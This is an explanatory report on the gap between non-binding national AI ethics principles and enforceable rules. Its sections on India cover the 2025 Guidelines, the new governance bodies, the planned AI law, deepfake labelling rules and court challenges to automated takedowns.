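# Enforcement gaps in national AI ethics charters in India, Brazil and South Africa

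## What a national AI ethics charter is, and what enforcing one would require

India, Brazil and South Africa have each published national principles for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). The principles cover topics such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and are meant for ministries, companies and researchers. None of them creates a legal duty. By December 2026, none of the three countries had passed a general AI law, although banks, hospitals, courts, political campaigns and anyone who handles personal data already faced binding rules that cover some uses of AI. The enforcement gap is the difference between the conduct the principles describe and the conduct that public bodies can and do compel.

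The term "AI ethics charter" here covers any national document that states principles for AI without creating a legal duty, whatever its official title. The main ones are:

- India: the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released in November 2025.
- Brazil: the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2021.
- South Africa: the National AI Policy Framework of 2024.

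Lawyers call such documents soft law. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, defines soft law as a programme that creates substantial expectations which government cannot directly enforce. Soft law was at first the main way of governing AI, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classes national AI strategies as soft law. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or resolution whose breach has a legal consequence. A sectoral rule is a binding rule for a single field, such as banking or medicine, applied by that field's regulator. Whether a text is binding depends on what happens to someone who ignores it, not on its tone, since a charter can be full of "must" and a statute can be vague.

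### From "AI systems should be fair" to an enforceable rule

Fairness is among the most common principles in AI ethics guidelines. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier reviewers found it in each of 36 sets of guidelines. A regulator or court could not act on the sentence "AI systems should be fair" until somebody supplied five things. The table illustrates them with a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan. This is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes with little or no human judgement.

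| Element of enforcement | What the sentence supplies | What a rule for bank lending might add |
|---|---|---|
| A specific duty | A value, with no measure | A limit on how far wrongful refusals may differ between groups |
| A named party who owes it | "AI systems", which cannot owe anything | The bank, even where it bought the software from someone else |
| A body with power to investigate | Nothing | A banking regulator that can demand the software, its records and its test results |
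| A sanction | Nothing | A fine, or an order to stop using the software |
| A remedy for the person harmed | Nothing | A fresh decision by a member of staff, and compensation for any loss |

The duty is the hardest of these to write, because "fair" has more than one defensible meaning. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan, and that 600 of the men and 400 of the women would repay it. Software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. It would be fair by one measure, because it would refuse nobody who would have repaid. It would fail another measure, equal approval rates, because it would approve 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The bank could bring both rates to 50%, but it would then refuse 100 men who would have repaid and lend to 100 women who would not. A regulator who relied only on the charter to fine the bank under either measure would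 be writing the rule after the bank had acted.

Deciding which party is responsible is a political choice as much as a technical one. The bank made the decision, but another company may have built the model, and a third may have sold the data. A rule that makes all of them responsible "according to their role" lets each blame the others until someone defines those roles. Sanctions and remedies also serve different purposes. A fine goes to the treasury and may deter other banks, but the applicant still has no loan. Redress, meaning correction or compensation for the person harmed, needs its own procedure, and the applicant must first know that software was involved.

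The five elements can come from several laws rather than one AI statute. A discrimination law may already contain the duty, a banking law may provide the investigator and the fine, and a consumer law may provide the compensation. Sectoral rules therefore matter a great deal in countries without a general AI law.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

The principles in all three countries draw on two international documents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly high-income states, adopted the older one, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. It has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Fairness is one of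 a dozen or so listed values that "AI actors", the organisations and people who build or run AI systems, should respect. India, Brazil and South Africa are not OECD members, but non-members may adhere to the Recommendation, and Brazil has done so. All three belong to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed AI principles based on the Recommendation.

The OECD classifies its Recommendations as "not legally binding", but they represent a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to fulfil. Members could have made this one binding by adopting it as a Decision, but chose not to. The only reporting deadline applies to an OECD committee, which must report to the OECD Council within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. The Recommendation contains no procedure for complaints against a state or a company.

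The second document is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the General Conference of the UN's education, science and culture agency adopted on 23 November 2021. Here too, member states should apply the text "on a voluntary basis", with whatever legislation or other measures they need. UNESCO's *Constitution* does require each member state to submit a recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it. A government can meet that duty by passing the text to the right ministry or to parliament, but the clause doesn't require either of them to act. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's head at the time, also said the agency would ask its 193 members to report regularly on their progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

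UNESCO's text goes well beyond the OECD's on enforcement. Under paragraph 55, states should make sure that someone investigates and redresses harms from AI, "by enacting strong enforcement mechanisms and remedial actions". Paragraph 29 calls for an effective remedy against discrimination and biased algorithmic decisions, and paragraph 68 for liability rules where existing law does not settle who answers for an AI system. People affected by a decision should also be able to learn the reasons for it and put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it. The text outlines most of the five elements, as advice to governments. A government that adopts the principles without the policy chapters has therefore adopted the half that needs no institutions. UNESCO has tried to help with the other half, and reports that in 2024 it assisted 60 member states in bringing the Recommendation into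 national legislation and policy.

### Counting guidelines that had any means of enforcement

Two surveys from the early 2020s measured how often AI guidelines provided for enforcement. Gutierrez and Marchant ran the larger one. They found 634 programmes dating from 2001 to the end of 2019 that dealt with AI governance and met their definition of soft law, and they labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes. Governments and other public bodies had created 36% of the programmes. About 30% of all the programmes publicly mentioned an enforcement or implementation mechanism.

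That 30% overstates how much enforcement there was. *Soft law 2.0*, a fuller account of the same survey, lists staff training, internal procedures, a budget line, an advisory committee and a senior "champion" among the mechanisms, alongside verification by outsiders. Few of these would give a regulator something to investigate or a harmed person a way to seek redress. The researchers also recorded what the programmes publicly promised, not what anyone later carried out. The share with all five elements must have been far smaller than 30%, and for soft law in the strict sense it is close to zero by definition.

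Corrêa and colleagues studied the legal force proposed in AI guidelines. They merged two public inventories of guidelines and added documents from web searches, for a total of 200 texts from 37 countries in five languages. Team members read and hand-coded the documents, and one person then reviewed all the coding. About 98% of the texts offered non-binding guidance and 4.5% proposed binding regulation; the figures overlap because a document could do both. A low overall figure for binding regulation is unsurprising because private bodies cannot make law, but even among documents from governments, which can, only 18.7% proposed it.

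Neither sample contains much evidence about the three countries. Corrêa and colleagues had three documents from Brazil, one from India and one from the whole of Africa, which they attribute partly to the languages they could read and the inventories they relied on. In the larger survey, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were the least represented regions, and the sub-Saharan programmes came from Kenya and Mauritius. Both samples are also old, since most of the documents date from 2017 to 2019. A later UNESCO report, summarised in Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, counted companies instead of guidelines but shows a similar gap between what is stated and what is done. In that report, 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, while 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage.

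### The case for soft law

Marchant helped produce the numbers less favorable to soft law, but he is also one of its best-known defenders. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) argues that the technology reaches the public before legislators can protect people from it, so waiting for hard law, even if it is the better instrument, can mean having no instrument at all. Marchant recalls discussions of nanotechnology some fifteen years earlier in which participants insisted that only hard law would do. In 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology.

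Guidelines are quicker to produce than statutes. MeitY formed its drafting committee in July 2025 and released the Indian guidelines that November. A ministry can also revise guidelines without a parliamentary vote, drop the parts that fail, and agree common wording with other countries more easily than it could align statutes. A period of voluntary practice can show legislators which harms are serious before they have to fix definitions and risk categories in law. Amlan Mohanty, who interviewed more than a dozen experts for a paper on AI self-regulation in India, says the main benefits of self-regulation include evidence about market behaviour and regulatory gaps, and a lighter load on regulators, who can then concentrate on high-risk uses.

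Soft law can also become binding in practice without legislation. Marchant points out that once an industry has settled on a set of principles, courts may hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring them, and insurers may refuse to cover it.

Defenders of soft law disagree about what the lack of enforcement means. Marchant treats it as a defect, and in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls soft law a "second-best approach". Mohanty treats it as part of the definition of self-regulation, because a framework that creates enforceable obligations is no longer self-regulation. Mohanty also considers self-regulation a complete way of managing risk that need not lead to law. If Mohanty is right, pointing to an enforcement gap is not in itself a criticism, and the question is whether some other pressure leads organisations to comply.

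Even so, both want something in place of the missing sanction. Marchant found that the programmes that worked had credible indirect enforcement and were perceived as legitimate. His example is stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed the agreed standards. *Soft law 2.0* adds the fear of legislation, which led video game publishers to set up their own age ratings, and access to benefits such as insurance or grants. Mohanty would make adherence a condition of public contracts and of funding under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. Mohanty would also reward it with places in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where selected firms test products with a regulator. The other proposals are transparency reports, voluntary audits where feasible, and a public institute to support the work.

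These conditions are demanding, and some of them rely on binding law. If a supplier must follow a principle to keep a government contract, the principle binds that supplier, and losing the contract is the sanction. The threat of legislation works only while companies believe that legislation may come. Marchant concedes that AI is a difficult case, because guidelines succeed most easily where companies gain from following them, and some AI guidelines would require companies to give up profit, for instance by not manipulating their users. Lending rules that made a bank lose good customers would face the same difficulty. The Indian law student Vrinda Pandey, in *India’s Soft Law Approach Towards AI Governance*, accepts that soft law can work and points to Britain, where sectoral regulators back the principles, and to Singapore, where officials have turned them into testable checklists. Pandey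 objects that India has the principles without comparable tools.

### Three ways that enforcement fails

"There is no enforcement" can describe three quite different situations, and each calls for a different repair.

A duty is missing when nobody has written down what a particular party must do. Every charter omits such duties by design. Pandey's complaint that the Indian guidelines mention graded liability but set no thresholds or consequences is about a missing duty. Parliament, or a regulator that already has the authority to make rules, would have to write the duty. Giving an agency more staff would not help, because they would have no breach to look for.

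A missing power means that the law imposes a duty but no authority can enforce it. The government may not have appointed the authority or brought the relevant sections into force, or the authority may exist but lack the power to demand records or impose fines. Courts can sometimes enforce the duty instead if the law lets individuals sue, but a person refused a loan by software will rarely have the evidence or money to do so. Closing this gap is as much an administrative task as a legal one, requiring appointments, commencement dates, a budget and powers of inspection.

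An unused power is harder to detect from outside. All five elements exist on paper and the authority is operating, but it brings no cases about AI. It may lack engineers, have more urgent work, or be reluctant to confront a ministry or a large employer. It may also have issued no fines because companies are obeying the law. Distinguishing weak enforcement from compliance requires other evidence, such as the number of complaints, the number of investigations the authority opened on its own initiative, and harms that journalists or researchers documented but the authority did not pursue. Complaints alone are a weak signal with AI, because many people never learn that software made a decision about them.

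## India's AI Governance Guidelines and the turn towards a law

India published its first national AI principles in 2021 and a second set in 2025, and made neither binding. Between the two, MeitY briefly tried to make platforms ask the government's permission before offering some AI models. By October 2026 the minister in charge was saying India needed a law.

### The 2021 principles and the 2024 advisory

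NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, published *Principles for Responsible AI* in February 2021. The seven principles, which it based on the Indian Constitution, are safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. In a second paper that August, it discussed how government, companies and researchers might put them into practice. For enforcement, it had proposed an oversight body in a November 2020 working document. The body would do research, help set standards and coordinate with sectoral regulators.

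NITI Aayog could not make its seven principles binding, because the cabinet created it by resolution in 2015 and no statute gives it authority over companies or ministries. It tried the principles out on airport face recognition in 2022, but no ministry turned them into binding rules. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, started from a different list. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, had published that list in August 2025 for the financial sector. Two NITI Aayog fellows sat on Ravindran's committee, so the think tank kept some influence.

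MeitY went well beyond principles on 1 March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, and to report back within 15 days. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law over its Gemini chatbot's answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

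It was unclear whether anyone had to obey the advisory. The Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act) lets the government make rules for platforms, but an advisory is not such a rule, and the Act contains no licensing scheme for AI models. MeitY relied instead on Section 79 of the Act, which protects a platform from liability for what its users post if the platform exercises due diligence. MeitY presented the advisory as part of that diligence, so a platform that ignored it risked losing the protection in a later lawsuit if the judge accepted MeitY's reading.

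Start-ups protested, and within days the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms. On 15 March MeitY issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and the reporting deadline but kept the warnings to users. The first version placed a specific duty on a named party, which neither set of principles does, but it lacked a clear legal power behind it.

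### What the 2025 Guidelines contain

MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Ravindran's committee had spent about four months on them, but the work began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group on AI. A subcommittee of that group produced a draft, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025, and MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions. This soft law therefore took longer to make than the committee's four months suggest.

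The committee calls its seven principles "sutras": trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these would fit in any AI charter. "Innovation over restraint" is unusual because it ranks two aims. Under it, officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when all else is equal. All else is seldom equal, so the principle will rarely decide a case, but it puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to restrict a product. The committee similarly advises regulators to put real and present harms first and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these are necessary. The March 2024 advisory had demanded such an approval.

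The Guidelines rely on companies adopting voluntary measures such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. The committee acknowledges that these lack legal force and carry no punishment. It proposes rewards instead: access to regulatory sandboxes, government certificates or ratings, technical help, and venture capital directed to responsible firms. It also hopes that firms will face pressure from published test results, from competitors and civil society groups that report violations, and from hearings before regulators or parliamentary bodies. Some of the measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, and the committee suggests that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months.

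The committee also wants to build some legal requirements into software, which it calls a "techno-legal" approach. Its example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system first used in Indian finance, which transfers personal data only when a digital token records the person's consent. A company using such a system cannot easily skip the consent step, so there is less need to detect violations afterwards. The committee concedes that a version for AI training would do little to govern what a model does once it is trained. The approach also works only for duties precise enough to program. Software can record whether consent was given, but an engineer asked to build in "fairness" would first have to choose between competing measures of it.

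A national database of AI incidents would collect reports of harm from companies, public bodies and individuals, partly through smaller databases that sectoral regulators could run. Companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties, because a firm that expects a fine will keep quiet and the committee wants the data to work out which risks are serious in India. The government would learn about harms from the database, but a report would not start any process against those responsible. Complaints by individuals would go through a separate channel.

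The action plan sorts these tasks into short, medium and long term but gives no dates. Short-term tasks include setting up the new bodies, reviewing the law for gaps, developing liability rules and laying the groundwork for the database. Medium-term tasks include running the database, amending existing laws where needed and piloting sandboxes. New laws come in the long term.

### The Guidelines and the five elements of enforcement

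The committee wrote that AI systems should produce fair, non-discriminatory outcomes. Its glossary defines fairness as freedom from "harmful bias or discrimination", but the bank in the lending example could not use that definition to decide whether to equalise approval rates or to approve everyone likely to repay. Some of the committee's advice to industry is more specific, such as that firms should publish transparency reports on the risk of harm and set up a complaints procedure, with answers in a "reasonable" time. The committee is inconsistent about whether complaints procedures are optional, because it says in one list of recommendations that they should be mandated but only recommends them in its advice to firms. Another body would have to issue any mandate.

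The Guidelines address anyone who develops or deploys AI in India, and favour graded liability based on a party's function, the level of risk and the care it took. The committee recognised that this could not work until the law classified those parties. The IT Act refers to "intermediaries", which include search engines and cyber cafes, but the term is a poor fit for a chatbot that composes its own answers. If a chatbot defames someone, section 79 may protect its provider if the provider counts as an intermediary; otherwise, the injured person has a far stronger claim. The committee thought the protection would not cover many systems that generate content, and asked for an amendment. In the parliamentary session of July and August 2026, a member asked whether generative AI services qualify as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it depends on the service, what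 the AI system does and the applicable provisions, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter for privacy professionals.

Sectoral regulators remain responsible for investigation, using the powers they already have. This suits banking, where the RBI can inspect lenders, but other fields have no equivalent. The committee's example of bias is an employment decision, yet its illustrative list of responsible agencies includes no labour ministry or employment regulator. The committee also acknowledges that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies and that regulatory capacity is limited.

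Sanctions likewise come only from existing law. The committee calls for timely and consistent enforcement, for example by applying the criminal code to impersonation by deepfake. It also notes, without quite endorsing it, the RBI committee's suggestion that financial regulators be tolerant of first-time or one-off errors by AI systems. A firm that breaks a voluntary commitment loses at most a certificate, a sandbox place or some reputation.

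The remedy for a person harmed by an AI system is to complain to the organisation that deployed it. The complaint channel should be visible and multilingual, and nobody should face retaliation for using it. The committee does not specify what the organisation must offer if the complaint is justified. Its list of agencies includes the Grievance Appellate Committee, but this government body hears appeals from users of online platforms, so it cannot help someone wronged by a hospital or an employer.

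Measured this way, the Guidelines point to enforcement that exists elsewhere and add none of their own. This is consistent with the committee's view that existing law covers many AI risks. It also means that the lack of a duty is India's first gap for any harm existing law doesn't cover.

### The three bodies

The committee recommended creating two bodies and expanding the role of an existing third. MeitY created both new bodies on 13 April 2026. The memorandum *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) established the group, and *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) established its advisers. The press reported the group's formation that month, but an account from August still called two of the three bodies proposals. The Guidelines had called the group the "AI Governance Group", and the change of name may explain some of the confusion.

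| Body | Proposal of November 2025 | What MeitY set up | Legal basis and role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | A small permanent body under the Principal Scientific Adviser, with sectoral regulators as members | The AI Governance and Economic Group: ten members under the IT minister, no regulators | Office memorandum; coordinates policy, studies risks, issues guidelines |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Experts in engineering, law, public administration and national security | Six members under MeitY's top civil servant, three of them from industry associations | Office memorandum; advises the group |
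| AI Safety Institute | Already in existence; to receive adequate resources | An institute within the IndiaAI Mission | Government programme; research, testing, draft standards |

An office memorandum is an internal notice of a decision. Neither memorandum cites a statute, and the minister who approved them could change or dissolve both bodies by issuing another. MeitY gave the group no power to demand records, inspect a system or impose a penalty, and the memoranda mention no staff or budget. The task closest to enforcement in the group's terms of reference, copied from the Guidelines, is to issue guidelines so that firms "are held accountable for compliance with local laws".

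The more important difference from the proposal is the group's membership. The committee had suggested seats for the telecoms, competition, data protection, banking and securities regulators, among others, but MeitY appointed none of them. It brought in the Chief Economic Adviser and the Department of Economic Affairs, and added three tasks about jobs and deployment, one of which is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the regulators' absence raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The criticism is strong because the Guidelines leave all enforcement to those regulators. The group can still consult them, and one of its tasks is to coordinate policy across regulators, but they have no seat on the body where the government settles its AI policy.

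The expert committee is smaller and closer to industry than the one described in the Guidelines. MeitY appointed two academics, one of them Ravindran, and representatives of three industry bodies: NASSCOM (software), the Data Security Council of India (data security) and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (hardware). It appointed nobody from a consumer or civil liberties group. MeitY's secretary chairs the committee and is also a member and the convenor of the group it advises. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), a notice from the state broadcaster, confirms that the committee's role is advisory.

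The AI Safety Institute is the oldest of the three bodies and the one meant to do technical work. Under the Guidelines, it is to test AI systems, draft standards and evaluation methods, train officials and explain how existing laws apply to AI. This could help regulators that have no engineers of their own. The committee did not propose giving the institute power to compel companies to submit models for testing, and in late 2025 it was still asking for adequate resources and a dedicated secretariat.

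### The argument over self-regulation

The drafting committee relied on voluntary measures partly because many harms from AI are already illegal in India, so an AI statute would duplicate some existing law. It also made the familiar arguments that soft law is flexible and yields evidence for later rules, and it did not want to burden an industry still at an early stage. One member, Mohanty, sees no need for self-regulation to lead to law, but the committee as a whole described self-regulation as a stage that could end in mandatory requirements.

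In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, Malhotra (2025) replies that India has tried trusting industries and professions to police themselves, with poor results. Malhotra, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, gives three examples: corruption in the Medical Council of India, which used to regulate doctors; the accounting fraud at the software company Satyam, exposed in 2009; and the fraud that the jeweller Nirav Modi allegedly carried out through a state-owned bank, exposed in 2018.

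These cases support a narrower conclusion than Malhotra draws. Binding rules existed in all three. The Medical Council was a statutory body with legal powers, Satyam was a listed company subject to company law and outside audit, and the bank was under RBI supervision. Oversight failed because the overseers were too close to those they oversaw, and a statute does not fix that by itself. In response to the audit failures, the government set up the National Financial Reporting Authority in 2018, which took over the oversight of large companies' auditors from the profession's own institute. By the same reasoning, whoever checks an AI company's claims should be independent of the industry, whether or not the underlying commitment is voluntary. The Guidelines are weak on this point because they count self-certification and peer monitoring as accountability.

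Malhotra also cites a closer parallel, the voluntary pledges that AI companies made to the White House. A 2024 review by *MIT Technology Review* found that the companies had made progress on technical measures, such as adversarial testing and watermarks, but had done badly on consumer protection and the use of personal data without consent. That pattern fits Marchant's point that soft law works best where companies gain from following it.

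Malhotra accepts that voluntary commitments might work under certain conditions. Customers need to be able to switch to competitors, but a study by India's competition authority found that a handful of large firms dominate several levels of the AI market. Innovation should serve stated social goals, and risk assessment should extend to matters such as lost jobs and environmental damage. Incident reports should be compulsory and public. Independent auditors should follow clear rules, and people who are harmed should have a defined route to redress. Several of these conditions would require binding law, so Malhotra's version of self-regulation differs considerably from the committee's.

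The disagreement over incident reports is practical. Compulsory public reporting would give victims and journalists information they could act on, but firms might define "incident" as narrowly as possible. Confidential reporting might reveal more incidents, but only if firms see some benefit in volunteering them. Regulators could require public reports of serious harm and accept confidential reports of near misses.

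### From "not needed" to a delayed consultation paper

The Guidelines state that a separate AI law is not needed "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks. The government told parliament in December 2025 that no law covering all sectors was required for the time being. Both statements left open the possibility of a later law.

By April 2026 officials were giving reporters different accounts of plans for AI legislation. The newspaper story *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation* cites one official who said a dedicated law was unnecessary for now, because AI in India was still at an early stage driven by innovation. In *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, Aryan (2026) cites senior officials who said the new group would probably push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India. The officials all spoke anonymously and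 may have been describing different time horizons.

S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, who had signed the foreword to the Guidelines eight months earlier, made the shift public on 3 July 2026. Krishnan said that new rules under existing laws had been enough for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but that newer threats might require more. "We may need to make a new law," Krishnan told reporters at a cybersecurity event, without giving a timetable (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

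On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that a consultation paper would appear within 30 days and form the basis for AI regulations (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). Its main subject would be safety, along with deepfakes, skills and inclusion. Vaishnaw repeated that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" and called for a techno-legal approach. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) adds that he expected industry to take the primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks. On 23 October he went further, saying that those risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

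Such a law could still leave much of the present arrangement in place. If companies carry out most of it themselves, parliament might add the missing duties without an outside body to check compliance. Until there is a text, it is unclear whether the government intends to create a regulator with its own powers, widen the powers of existing regulators, or give industry codes a basis in law.

The 30 days ran out in early November, and the consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This is Marchant's pacing problem at an early stage, since the technology is outrunning a consultation paper rather than a statute. Work on copyright is further behind. The Guidelines left the use of copyrighted works in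 AI training to a separate government committee, which finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised the second within two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) found that the committee had not prepared the second paper by October 2026.

After a consultation, the government would have to draft a bill, take it through parliament, write the detailed rules and bring the sections into force. This process can be slow. For example, parliament passed India's data protection statute in August 2023, but it was still not in force when Ravindran's committee finished its work in 2025, because the government had not issued the rules.

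## India's binding rules on synthetic media, personal data and finance

India can bind companies that use AI without passing a new statute, because ministries and regulators can make rules under laws they already administer. This can be quick. MeitY published draft rules on AI-generated media on 22 October 2025, and the final version took effect on 20 February 2026. That was about as long as the committee's work on the voluntary Guidelines took. Data protection has been much slower. Parliament passed a statute in 2023, but companies still do not have to comply with most of it. In finance, there is a short binding clause on AI and a long list of recommendations.

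### Labels for synthetic media

MeitY (2026) made the synthetic media rules by amending the Information Technology Rules of 2021. The rules bind intermediaries, the IT Act's term for services that store or pass on other people's content. An intermediary whose tools can create or spread synthetic media must control what users do with those tools. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India have extra duties for uploads.

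The rules cover audio and visual material that a computer has created or altered, that seems authentic, and that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. They leave out routine good-faith editing, ordinary documents and teaching material, and changes that only improve things like accessibility or translation. They also leave out text, so a chatbot's false written account of someone's life needs no label. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that Prasada, the junior IT minister, nevertheless counted synthetic text among the threats when he described the rules to parliament in August 2026.

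Providers of these tools must use technical measures to stop users from making or sharing unlawful synthetic media. This includes child sexual abuse imagery, intimate images made without consent, false documents, and portrayals of a real person or event that are likely to deceive. All other synthetic media must carry a prominent label or, if it is audio, a notice at the start. Providers must also embed permanent metadata identifying the tool, as far as technically feasible, and must not let users remove it. Before publishing an upload, large platforms must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label it if it is.

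The gazetted text sets no minimum size for the label and requires only that a visual label be "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable". Some accounts of the rules say that the label must fill 10% of the image, but that figure comes from the October draft. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports that a more flexible standard replaced the 10% rule, and a summary by the legal publisher SCC Online (2026) gives no size either. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), which followed on 26 February, altered only references to criminal statutes. The looser wording suits many formats, but it makes a breach harder to prove than under the 10% rule, which anyone could have checked by measuring the label.

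### Removal deadlines and the loss of legal protection

The amendment also cut the time platforms have to act on official notices and users' complaints, whether or not AI made the content. Vikaspedia, a public information portal, lists the new limits in its guide *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*.

| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
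|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

An official needs written authorisation to send such notices, and a police officer must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. The amendment lets a police force have several authorised officers. The Delhi Home Department (2026) issued a notification under this provision on 2 June.

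The main sanction under these rules is the loss of protection under section 79 of the IT Act, which depends on the due diligence that the rules define. No regulator fines platforms under them as a banking supervisor fines a bank. If a deepfake video defames a politician who then sues the platform, the platform can invoke section 79, and the court will ask whether it followed the rules. A large platform that knowingly permitted or promoted unlawful or unlabelled synthetic media, or failed to act on it, is treated as having failed in its due diligence. It then loses the protection, but the politician still has to prove that it is liable for defamation.

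This gives the removal duties much more force than the labelling duties. A platform that ignores a notice about unlawful content risks being sued or prosecuted over that content. If it leaves a harmless AI-generated travel video unlabelled, it breaches the rules, but nobody has a claim over the video that section 79 would have blocked. The IT Act's general penalty for breaches with no specific penalty is small and unlikely to worry a large company. No Indian court is known to have withdrawn a platform's protection over a missing AI label.

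The two-hour limit is the most useful part of the rules for someone who appears in a deepfake. The rules provide no compensation, but under them users are warned that a platform may reveal a violator's identity to the victim where the law allows it, which would help the victim sue.

### Automated blocking and the objections to it

Most of the dispute concerns another change. Rule 4(4) now requires large platforms to use automated tools against rape and child abuse imagery, and against exact copies of content they have already removed after an official notice or court order. Previously, they only had to "endeavour" to use such tools.

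*India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports, from Meta's own disclosures, that the company restricted 5.44 million Facebook and Instagram items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Only Indonesia had more. By the Indian government's count, agencies sent platforms notices covering about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or almost 2,000 a day, and 82% came from state authorities. Many notices go through Sahyog, a government portal launched in 2024.

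The Meta figure covers unlawful content of every kind, so it is not a count of deepfakes. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. Removing one video that thousands of people had reposted would add thousands to the total. The figure also comes without an error rate. If 1% of those blocks were mistaken, the tools would have blocked about 54,000 lawful posts in six months.

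The best evidence of error comes from individual cases. On 25 November 2026 Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down rule 4(4). *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) reports that the blocked posts included a wedding invitation, birthday wishes and material about a lecture that Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house of parliament, gave in Chicago. Meta blocked and restored the Chicago post on the same day. The notices to users cited an automated system but disclosed no order or reason. Jain alleges that Meta used Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords, which would go well beyond the rule. The blocking may instead have been unintended. If officials had ordered the removal of a post containing a photograph, matching software might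 have flagged the same photograph in a lawful post. Neither explanation has been tested in court. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the next hearing is on 18 January 2027.

Other cases do not involve the Congress party's own accounts. Instagram restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October. It also blocked two videos by the legal news site LiveLaw about Supreme Court proceedings. On 19 November the Delhi High Court called for responses to the site's petition (LiveLaw, 2026). In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging Sahyog and an amendment on content blocking, and the court gave the government until 29 July to reply (Benwal, 2026).

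The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the Sahyog portal in September 2025. X later asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

Sinha objects more broadly that officials can now bypass section 69A of the IT Act, the older blocking power. When the Supreme Court upheld that section in 2015, it relied on the narrow grounds for blocking and on safeguards such as reasoned orders and a chance for the speaker to be heard. Notices through Sahyog can cite any law, and the speaker may learn of a notice only after the post has been removed. The February amendment also assures platforms that they will keep their section 79 protection if they take content down under the rules, whereas they may lose it if they leave unlawful content up. With three hours to decide, a platform has little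 reason to defend a doubtful post. Singh reports the same concern about satire and parody.

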